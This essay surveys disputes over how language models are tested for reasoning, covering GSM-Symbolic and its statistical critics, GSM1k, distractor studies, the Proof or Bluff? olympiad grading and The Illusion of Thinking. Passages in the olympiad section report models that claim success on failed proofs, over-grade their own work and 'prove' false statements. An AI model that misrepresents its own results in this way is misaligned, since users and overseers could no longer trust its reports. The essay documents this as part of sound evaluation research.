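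The September title is defensible if planning means solving problems whatever names they use, since no ordinary model could do that. A reader who saw only the title would not know that this was the standard, or that "LLMs" excluded o1. Many researchers use the term more broadly. Corrêa and colleagues call GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 large language models, so their results appear to contradict the group's slogan more directly than they do. The second half of the title, "Can LRMs?", fairly reflected mixed results. The group's later titles stopped stating a conclusion. One of them, as listed in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), is *A systematic evaluation of the planning and scheduling abilities of the reasoning model o1*.

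Corrêa and colleagues changed their title in the other direction, from a neutral one in 2025 to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The new title is accurate if we count solved problems in these eight domains. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, and with random strings it solved 3 fewer. But the title leaves out that planners return only valid plans and need far less hardware. LAMA used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, while the researchers cite an estimate of more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory for DeepSeek R1. In 2025 they wrote that they did not intend to claim that language models could replace planners.

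## GSM-Symbolic and altered school maths problems

Kambhampati's group renamed the objects in planning problems to test whether models relied on familiar words. In an October 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something similar with questions from GSM8K, a popular test of elementary math for language models.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because even the largest models of the time did badly at problems with several steps. Hired writers produced about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps and need only basic arithmetic. The researchers thought a bright middle school student could solve all of them. They avoided problems that differed only in superficial details, so that a model could not do well by learning a few patterns.

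Their paper also made a pessimistic forecast that soon went out of date. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the problems, scores rose slowly with model size. A naive extrapolation suggested that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80%. They used this to argue for a different method, in which a second model picks the best of many attempts. Three years later, Google's Gemma 2 scored 85% with 9 billion parameters and a single attempt, and the best models scored about 95%. But the questions had been public since 2021, so contamination could explain some of that progress.

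### One question in several forms

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing their names and numbers with variables. Each number has a permitted range, and conditions ensure that the answer makes sense, for example that it is a whole number. The team filled in each template 50 times to create GSM-Symbolic, a set of 50 versions of the 100-question test.

The researchers made other sets by removing a clause from each question or adding one or two. The last set, GSM-NoOp, has an irrelevant statement in each question. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.) One question is about the price of a 60-minute phone call. The paper does not show this question with other numbers or an irrelevant statement, so those two rows are invented.

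| Version | Price of the call | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | $0.60 a minute, then $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause added | As standard, then $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | As above, with 25% off any bill over $10 | $18 |
| New numbers (invented) | $0.70 a minute, then $0.40 after 10 minutes | $27 |
| Irrelevant statement (invented) | As standard; calls were 10% cheaper last year | $31 |

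In one GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

### Strong and weak models

Each prompt contained eight solved problems and asked the model to work step by step. The first four models in the table are OpenAI's, and the others are smaller open models. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those in every column except the first are averages over the 50 versions.

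| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
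| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models' scores. GSM-Symbolic says in its introduction that every model's performance dropped on its benchmark, but its results show that three models, including o1-mini, did slightly or considerably better. Adding clauses to the problems greatly lowered small models' scores but did not lower o1-preview's.

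Only the irrelevant statement lowered every model's score substantially. According to a figure caption in the paper, newer models declined more than older ones, which is true in percentage points but misleading. Mistral 7B lost only 20 points because it started with only 30, but those 20 points were two-thirds of its correct answers. o1-preview lost about a sixth of its correct answers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, who published *The Illusion of Thinking* the following year, define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They argue that superficial changes would not affect a model that reasoned this way. They conclude that models' reasoning may be "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching", meaning that models match a question to similar solutions from training, including fairly abstract ones. Their conclusion covers current language models in general, although 21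 of the 25 they tested were open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

### How much of the variation was chance

A test score is only an estimate of the share of all questions of the same kind that a model would get right. If that share is *p*, the score on *n* independent questions will typically differ from it by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points when *p* is 80% and about 2.2 points when *p* is 95%.

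Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used this reasoning to criticise the Apple paper for treating the variation between the 50 versions as evidence of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. But its average was 79.1%, which gives a standard error of about 4.1 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 random results usually lie about 4.5 standard errors apart, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 18 points. The actual variation was smaller, probably because all 50 versions used the same templates, and a template that the model always or never solves adds no variation.

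GSM-Symbolic also reported that scores varied more as questions became harder, and suggested that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. Some of that increase follows from the standard error formula, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. As a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, its standard error on 100 questions rises from 3 points to 5, then shrinks as accuracy falls further. When two added clauses brought Gemma 2 2B's average down to 1.3%, the standard deviation of its scores was 1.4 points, less than half that on the standard questions.

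Chance also affects the comparison with the original 100 questions, because each model has only one score on them. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors, which researchers usually treat as compatible with chance. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

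Two of those four significant results may come from a clerical error. The paper gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic, though their scores on the original questions differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share both figures. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so somebody probably copied the results from one row to another. Gemma 7B's apparent drop of 24 points is the largest in the paper.

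Scores may have changed even where the difference was not statistically significant, and most of them fell. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models from different families together and found weak evidence of a real drop. That comparison treats the models as independent evidence, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model's score would tend to fall.

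### The Apple team's reply

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their own test found nearly all the drops significant, but it treated the score on the original questions as exact. That leaves out most of the uncertainty, because that score comes from only 100 answers.

They also reject the assumption that a reasoner's answers should vary randomly at all. In their view, a model that understands a question should answer every version of it correctly, and one that doesn't should always fail. They support this with versions that change only the names and keep the calculation the same. Gemma 2 9B answered the original question correctly but still got some of these versions wrong.

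This is a better argument than the one from overall variation, because it compares answers to the same question and so rules out harder arithmetic as the cause. It shows that the model is unreliable, but concluding that the model doesn't reason also requires assuming that a reasoner never slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people's answers vary too. They believe the variation is extremely small on questions this simple, but they did not measure it.

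Comparing each question with its own variants also detects a drop more sensitively. Ivanova and colleagues could not do this because the GSM-Symbolic paper gave no results for individual questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each template. They found a significant difference for eight of the 20, so the drop is real for some small models but far from universal.

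### Larger numbers

Harder arithmetic could explain part of the drop. Solving a word problem requires working out which calculations to do and then doing them correctly. Ivanova and colleagues count only the first as reasoning, since a calculator can do the second.

The critics examined a template that the Apple paper prints as an example. The original question is about 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, and asks how many are bouncy balls. The answer is 14. The template requires a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, so it can't generate the original question and the new sums are always larger. The critics used two models' mistakes in simple addition to estimate how often each would do all the arithmetic correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the originals. This 4.5-point difference is most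 of the model's overall drop, but it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by about 8. Arithmetic errors explain even less of the drop caused by adding clauses to the problems. With two clauses added, 97.1% of the equations were correct. If arithmetic were the only difficulty, a solution with six calculations would be right about 84% of the time, but the model scored 41.8%.

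Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic questions are larger across the whole set. When they took this into account, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also had the models write short programs and let a computer do the calculations. Phi-2's drop was then no longer significant, which suggests that the model had set up the problems well enough but got the arithmetic wrong.

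Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B other than patterns learned in training. The drop was significant only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not account for it. The Apple team's explanation therefore fits some models, but a different one fits Phi-2, and many of the models showed no clear drop.

### A test with newly written problems

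Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had already looked for contamination in GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. People wrote every problem without help from a language model, and the team kept the set private so that developers could not train on it.

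The researchers tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K by asking for problems with similar numbers of steps and discarding some so that the answers would be about as large. Given five problems, one of them new, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

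Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. With over 1,200 questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is just over 1 point, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. The correlation was modest, and the researchers also suspected indirect causes, such as developers choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

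GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic gave broadly similar results, but the two teams interpreted them very differently. Zhang and colleagues note that Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, and conclude that even models with inflated scores can reason at an elementary level, just less well than the scores suggest. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops they found as a sign that models do not really reason. A model that had only memorised answers could not solve half of a set of unseen problems, so GSM1k rules out memorisation as the whole explanation, but not the more abstract pattern matching that Mirzadeh and colleagues had in mind.

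### The irrelevant statements

Chance cannot explain the results on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original questions, and GPT-4o's drop of 32 points is more than six times the standard error. Larger numbers cannot explain the results either, because the irrelevant statement added to each question leaves the correct calculation unchanged.

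The Apple team tried to help the models by putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant statement. This made little difference to some models, though a few weaker ones improved considerably. The team then used eight other GSM-NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant statements. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. The team took this as a sign of deeper problems that examples or fine-tuning could not easily fix.

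*GSM-Symbolic* does not report trying the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. A year earlier, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Models did worse, but an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped. Testing without that instruction is closer to ordinary use, though.

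Some of the statements may also be less irrelevant than the team intended. In one question, 10 loaves cost $9 each and 10 muffins cost $3 each, and the solver must work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong if the question is read literally, but someone might reasonably assume that the donation is there for a reason.

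Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one question, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given current prices that were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291.

### Whether people are distracted too

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that one would not expect such variation from a grade-school student who really understood math, but they tested no students. Without a human score on the same questions, nobody can say whether people would do better than the models on GSM-NoOp, or by how much.

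Shi and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such questions difficult, explains that students do worse with unnecessary information because they believe they should use every number. The Apple team explains the models' mistakes similarly, saying the models probably learned from problems that contained only the necessary information.

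Adults also calculate when they don't need to. In three studies with 3,193 participants in total, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, found that numbers in a problem tempted people to do arithmetic even when the answer required none. Problems with greater numerical demands led to more unnecessary arithmetic and fewer correct answers.

But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, a study of pupils in grades 3 to 6, found that problems with irrelevant numbers were not significantly harder than ordinary ones. These studies used different problems from GSM-NoOp, so they can't show that people would lose 32 points as GPT-4o did. They do show that being distracted by irrelevant numbers is poor evidence of an inability to reason, since people who can reason are sometimes distracted in the same way.

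### Distractor tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers found the same weakness with other questions. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant numbers to word problems and reported that scores fell by an average of about 26% relative to their original level. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the distractors precisely by generating problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on each other. The distractors still significantly affected the models.

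Both teams improved performance by training models on problems with distractors. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training also helped with kinds of problems not in the training set. The Apple team had doubted that more training would help, but it did not train a model to ignore irrelevant statements. Its fine-tuning experiment used only one small model, trained on questions with one added clause and tested on questions with two.

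The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was then one of the strongest models available. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the testers had Opus write 945 statements in the same style that were meant to be irrelevant. All three models did much worse with these statements added, roughly as in the original paper. The testers then used GPT-5.5 to pick out the statements that were truly irrelevant, and it kept only 117. On the questions with those statements, the models scored at most 2 points lower than without them, and none of the differences was significant.

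In one rejected statement, three of a basketball player's baskets were later reviewed and counted as two points each instead of three. That plausibly changes his total, so a model that used it would not be making a mistake. A statement that GPT-5.5 kept describes a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, which does not apply to the number in the question.

The filter may also have made the test too easy, because the model that chose the statements may have kept those that models most easily ignore. With 117 questions, the testers could also have missed a drop of a few points. When Opus did the filtering instead, it kept 36% of the statements, and the drops were still not significant. But Opus had also written the statements, and the two models' judgements agreed only weakly.

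The post's own results do not support its conclusion that the Apple paper's observations were valid for the models of 2024 but no longer describe the best ones. The version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared also did almost as well with the filtered statements as with none, and the newer models still did badly with the unfiltered ones. The choice of statements therefore mattered much more than the age of the model. Only a few of Apple's own statements are public, so it is unknown how many would pass such a filter.

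## Olympiad proofs in 2025 and "Proof or Bluff?"

By early 2025, the best reasoning models did about as well as top students on the AIME, an American high school contest in which every answer is a whole number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They used the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder contest for which students qualify partly through the AIME. Each problem requires a full written argument. The researchers work at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and run MathArena, which tests models on new math contests. They published their first results on 27 March 2025.

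### Fresh problems and written proofs

The team tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. These models had finished training before any solutions appeared online, so contamination, which complicated the GSM8K results, was very unlikely.

Asking for proofs also prevented models from scoring well by guessing. Problem 5 asks which positive whole numbers *k* make a certain expression a whole number for every positive whole number *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. Someone who tries a few small cases will soon guess "all even numbers", and a test of final answers would give that guess full marks. The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. One model, QwQ, worked out that even numbers satisfy the condition but then gave its final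 answer as 2. The researchers blame training that rewards models for putting a single answer in a box.

Each model tried each problem four times. The team prompted the models for a complete proof and warned that skipping steps would lower the grade. It used the highest reasoning setting for OpenAI's models and allowed most of the others up to 64,000 tokens. This was a reasonable effort to bring out the models' ability, though they got no feedback or chance to revise.

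The four graders had all competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of team selection. Two of them independently graded each solution out of 7, with partial credit. They wrote the marking schemes themselves, because the USAMO does not publish any. In the first round, they did not know which model had written each solution. The table shows the scores averaged over the four attempts, taken from a version of the paper for a July 2025 workshop.

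| Model | When tested | Score out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | Later | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | First round | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First round | 1.8 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First round | 1.5 | 4% |
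| QwQ | First round | 1.2 | 3% |
| o1-pro | First round | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | First round | 0.9 | 2% |

None of the 144 solutions in the first round earned full marks. The abstract of the first version of *Proof or Bluff?* named o3-mini as the leading model on final-answer contests, but o3-mini scored lowest on proofs. The bottom seven models scored too close together to rank, but all clearly did much worse on proofs than their AIME results would suggest.

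The team also had models grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

### How the proofs failed

The graders recorded the first serious error in each failed solution and sorted these errors into four types:

- **Logic:** The solution makes an unjustified step. Claude 3.7 proved a statement for one case and then treated it as true for all of them.
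- **Assumption:** The solution relies on something unproven or false. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took it for granted that a point lay outside a circle.
- **Creativity:** The whole approach is wrong. One problem describes a game that Alice can always win, but most models set out to prove that Bob wins.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** The solution contains a critical miscalculation. The original DeepSeek R1 made more of these errors than the other models.

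Logic errors were the most common. The models generally calculated well, so arithmetic mistakes explain little here, though they explained part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic.

Some models generalized a pattern from small cases without proving it. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the graders could not find. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. The exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

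One of the team's criticisms is less convincing because it is about how the models reached correct proofs. Nine of the 44 solutions to the geometry problem were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations instead of geometric insight. The researchers call this "particularly concerning" because such methods rarely work on harder problems, which may be true.

### From under 5% to gold in four months

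Like Kambhampati's group, the MathArena team kept testing new models and publishing the results. Petrov and colleagues reported in the abstract of a 30 April revision that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 25%, while every other model remained below 5%. They consulted Google's page on the model on 3 April, so they probably tested it within days of publishing the paper's first version.

The evaluation was later extended to o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek R1. These models came out after the problems were public, so contamination could have raised their scores. It is less clear whether contamination could have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The workshop paper counts it as available before the problems were released, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project, reports a best score of just below 5% among models released before the contest.

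On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO. The programmer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement. According to Wei, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems.

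Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later, Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Its system solved the same five problems and also scored 35 out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Both systems failed problem 6, on which 569 of the 630 student contestants scored zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

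IMO graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI relied on three former IMO medalists who, according to Wei, all agreed on the scores. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported objections that OpenAI had not followed the official marking guidelines and that nobody could verify its claim. One of the critics, Thang Luong, led Google's effort and so had an interest in the comparison. The dispute matters little for the history of *Proof or Bluff?* because Google's officially graded result came so soon after OpenAI's.

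Meanwhile, publicly available models still did badly. Marcus pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that MathArena had tested several of them on the same IMO problems, and none scored high enough for a bronze medal. When hardmaru posted the link *Evaluating publicly available LLMs on IMO 2025* to the discussion site Hacker News, readers wondered which result to believe. "Both are true," one replied, explaining that OpenAI had spent far more on computing than MathArena's roughly $400.

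Results also depended on the procedure used to run the model. In the same week, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported solving five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. They used a series of prompts with many added steps and checked the solutions themselves. If their grading was right, MathArena's simpler test had accurately measured the model's performance under its own conditions but greatly underestimated what the model could do with more help.

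### A result about March or a lasting limit

*Proof or Bluff?* can be read as a report on the models available when it appeared. Read that way, it was sound, since careful grading of fresh problems leaves little room for another explanation of the scores, but it quickly went out of date. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the writer, who took roughly this view from the start, recalls writing in March that models like o3-mini had much of the "raw material" for many of the USAMO problems, and that minor improvements could probably let them solve these. He notes that Google's Deep Think had solved one of the harder USAMO problems by May.

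Petrov and colleagues tested existing models and did not try to train better ones, so they had no evidence for the broader reading that language models lack the ability to write rigorous proofs and will go on lacking it. Most of their claims are about "current" models. But they also wrote that these models were "still far from capable" of rigorous olympiad reasoning, and suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient, which could lead a reader to expect the failure to last.

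Some people did write about language models in similarly general terms. In the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter wrote that current models "still don't reliably understand what a proof is". Huang and Yang wrote in their abstract that language models "struggle with Olympiad-level tasks", then reported that one could solve most of an olympiad. Both statements generalise from some models to all current ones, but neither is a prediction that the failure will be permanent, so they are weak evidence that people took *Proof or Bluff?* as proof of a lasting limit.

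OpenAI announced its result 114 days after the paper first appeared, and Google announced its own two days later. These were the first gold-level results to contradict the broad reading. If that reading means only that language models cannot get beyond trivial scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% had already contradicted it, at most 34 days after the paper appeared. Google had also reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO, eight months before the paper. That result did not show that a model could write an ordinary proof, because people had translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which software can check proofs, and the system worked in Lean.

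The gold medals do not refute the conclusion of "Proof or Bluff?" that "substantial advances" would be necessary. Wei credited OpenAI's result to new general methods in reinforcement learning and to more computation while answering. Epoch AI's writer thought instead that Google's system had realised existing potential. Huang and Yang's result supports his view, because they used an existing model.

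Commenters also changed their predictions. One commenter on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025) wrote that Google's system "can now write proofs well automatically" and expected regular reasoning models to have enough training data to understand proofs within months.

### Near-perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 USAMO was a fair successor to the original test. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, though contamination is possible for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI released it in April 2026, a month after the contest. Among other leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. A panel of models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. GPT-5.4's grades were almost identical to the final human ones, although o3-mini had been useless as a grader a year earlier.

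The organisers of the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, also graded AI solutions in December 2025, knowing that models had written them. A DeepSeek model working with additional software scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that companies had submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. The article reports the scores as the companies' claims and quotes no organiser confirming them. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report, presents both scores as officially graded, but its supporting quote also comes from Xiaohongshu.

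Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Claude graded that test. Cline, a company that makes coding software, also gave GPT-5.6 Sol full marks in its blog post *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), and credited DeepSeek with gold, for which the cutoff was 29 points. These private tests lack the authority of the IMO's own grading, but MathArena's results had already shown that models could do very well on new olympiad problems.

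Models can now write olympiad proofs, but they still bluff. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team altered 87 statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not prove it. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, claimed to have proved about 62% of the false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for over 95% of them, and GPT-5.5 for about 28%. Asking for a proof implies that the statement is true, so this test encourages bluffing more than the USAMO did. But mathematicians also ask for proofs of statements that turn out to be false, and they would have to check these models' answers themselves.

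## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and its rebuttals

In June 2025, between the first results of *Proof or Bluff?* and the olympiad gold medals, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to measure how a reasoning model's accuracy changes when a problem gets bigger but its rules stay the same. Contest maths was unsuitable because nobody can adjust its difficulty in small steps and models may have seen the questions. The team noted that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better. Contamination may have raised the models' 2024 scores.

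They used four puzzles instead, and set the difficulty of each with a single number, *N*:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, *N* discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs.
- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They must change sides by sliding forward into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 24 with four checkers of each colour.
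- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- In Blocks World, the solver combines two stacks of blocks into one in which blocks from the two stacks alternate. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3. They chose these models because users can read their reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1, but measured only their accuracy. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and gave the models no tools. A simulator played through each list of moves. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one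 illegal move made the answer wrong.

### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, all the models scored zero or close to it, though the reasoning models could handle larger puzzles before failing. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. In River Crossing, most failed with just three pairs.

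As a puzzle grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning before answering. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

The team also extracted every candidate solution from the models' reasoning. On easy puzzles, a model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right one only after many wrong attempts. Beyond the point of collapse, it never found one and often stuck to an early wrong answer.

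In another test, the researchers put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as they had without it.

"The Illusion of Thinking" states in its abstract that the models "fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently", and its conclusion suggests that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence from four puzzles and a handful of models, and the paper's limitations section acknowledges that the puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning.

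### Whether the answers were too long to write

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that most of these failures came from the design of the experiment. The comment is dated 10 June and credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. Its first objection is that long solutions may not fit in the space allowed. At about 10 tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi solutions have these lengths:

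| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the moves for 13 discs, so a failure at that size is clearly an artefact of the test. But the list for eight discs takes up only 4% of the limit, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before they could have run out of tokens.

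The comment therefore relies on a different explanation, that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. It quotes one model's output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In the blog post *On Illusion of Thinking*, msukhareva objects that the evidence for this is a screenshot in a single tweet.

Apple's researchers had better evidence against the claim that the models stopped on purpose. If a model did so, its moves should be correct up to that point. But when the simulator ran the failed eight-disc solutions, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 (or around move 50, according to another passage in the revised paper). With ten discs, it came around move 100 of 1,023. In both cases, the models were making mistakes long before length could have been a problem.

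The length objection may still apply to the largest puzzle Apple kept. Apple told models to list every move while reasoning and again in the answer. Doing this for 12 discs would take about 82,000 tokens. Lawsen notes that models usually skip the first list, so the number of answers affected is uncertain.

### Small errors over many moves

Another objection is that all-or-nothing scoring makes small errors look like a collapse, as in the dispute over emergence. The Twitter user scaling01, who posted the screenshot, made a version of this argument. In the passage msukhareva quotes, scaling01 says that choosing tokens partly at random, as chatbots normally do, will eventually put a wrong digit in a long list. But scaling01 did not expect this to explain the whole drop.

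*The Illusion of Thinking* reports that DeepSeek R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time, a figure that makes it possible to check the argument. If every move carries the same independent risk of error, R1 must have got about 99.3% of its moves right. At that rate, it would solve the seven-disc puzzle about 43% of the time and the nine-disc puzzle about 3%, so a model with constant accuracy per move would appear to collapse within two discs. R1's score did collapse at nine discs, which fits, because a model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time.

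R1's score of 18.2% at eight discs is impossible with exactly 25 answers. It may be 4 out of 22, if the researchers discarded three answers in the wrong format. With so few answers, R1's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 39%.

Early mistakes are consistent with this explanation but are evidence against Lawsen's. A model that gets 98% of its moves right will make its first mistake around move 50 on average, and will complete the eight-disc puzzle less than 1% of the time.

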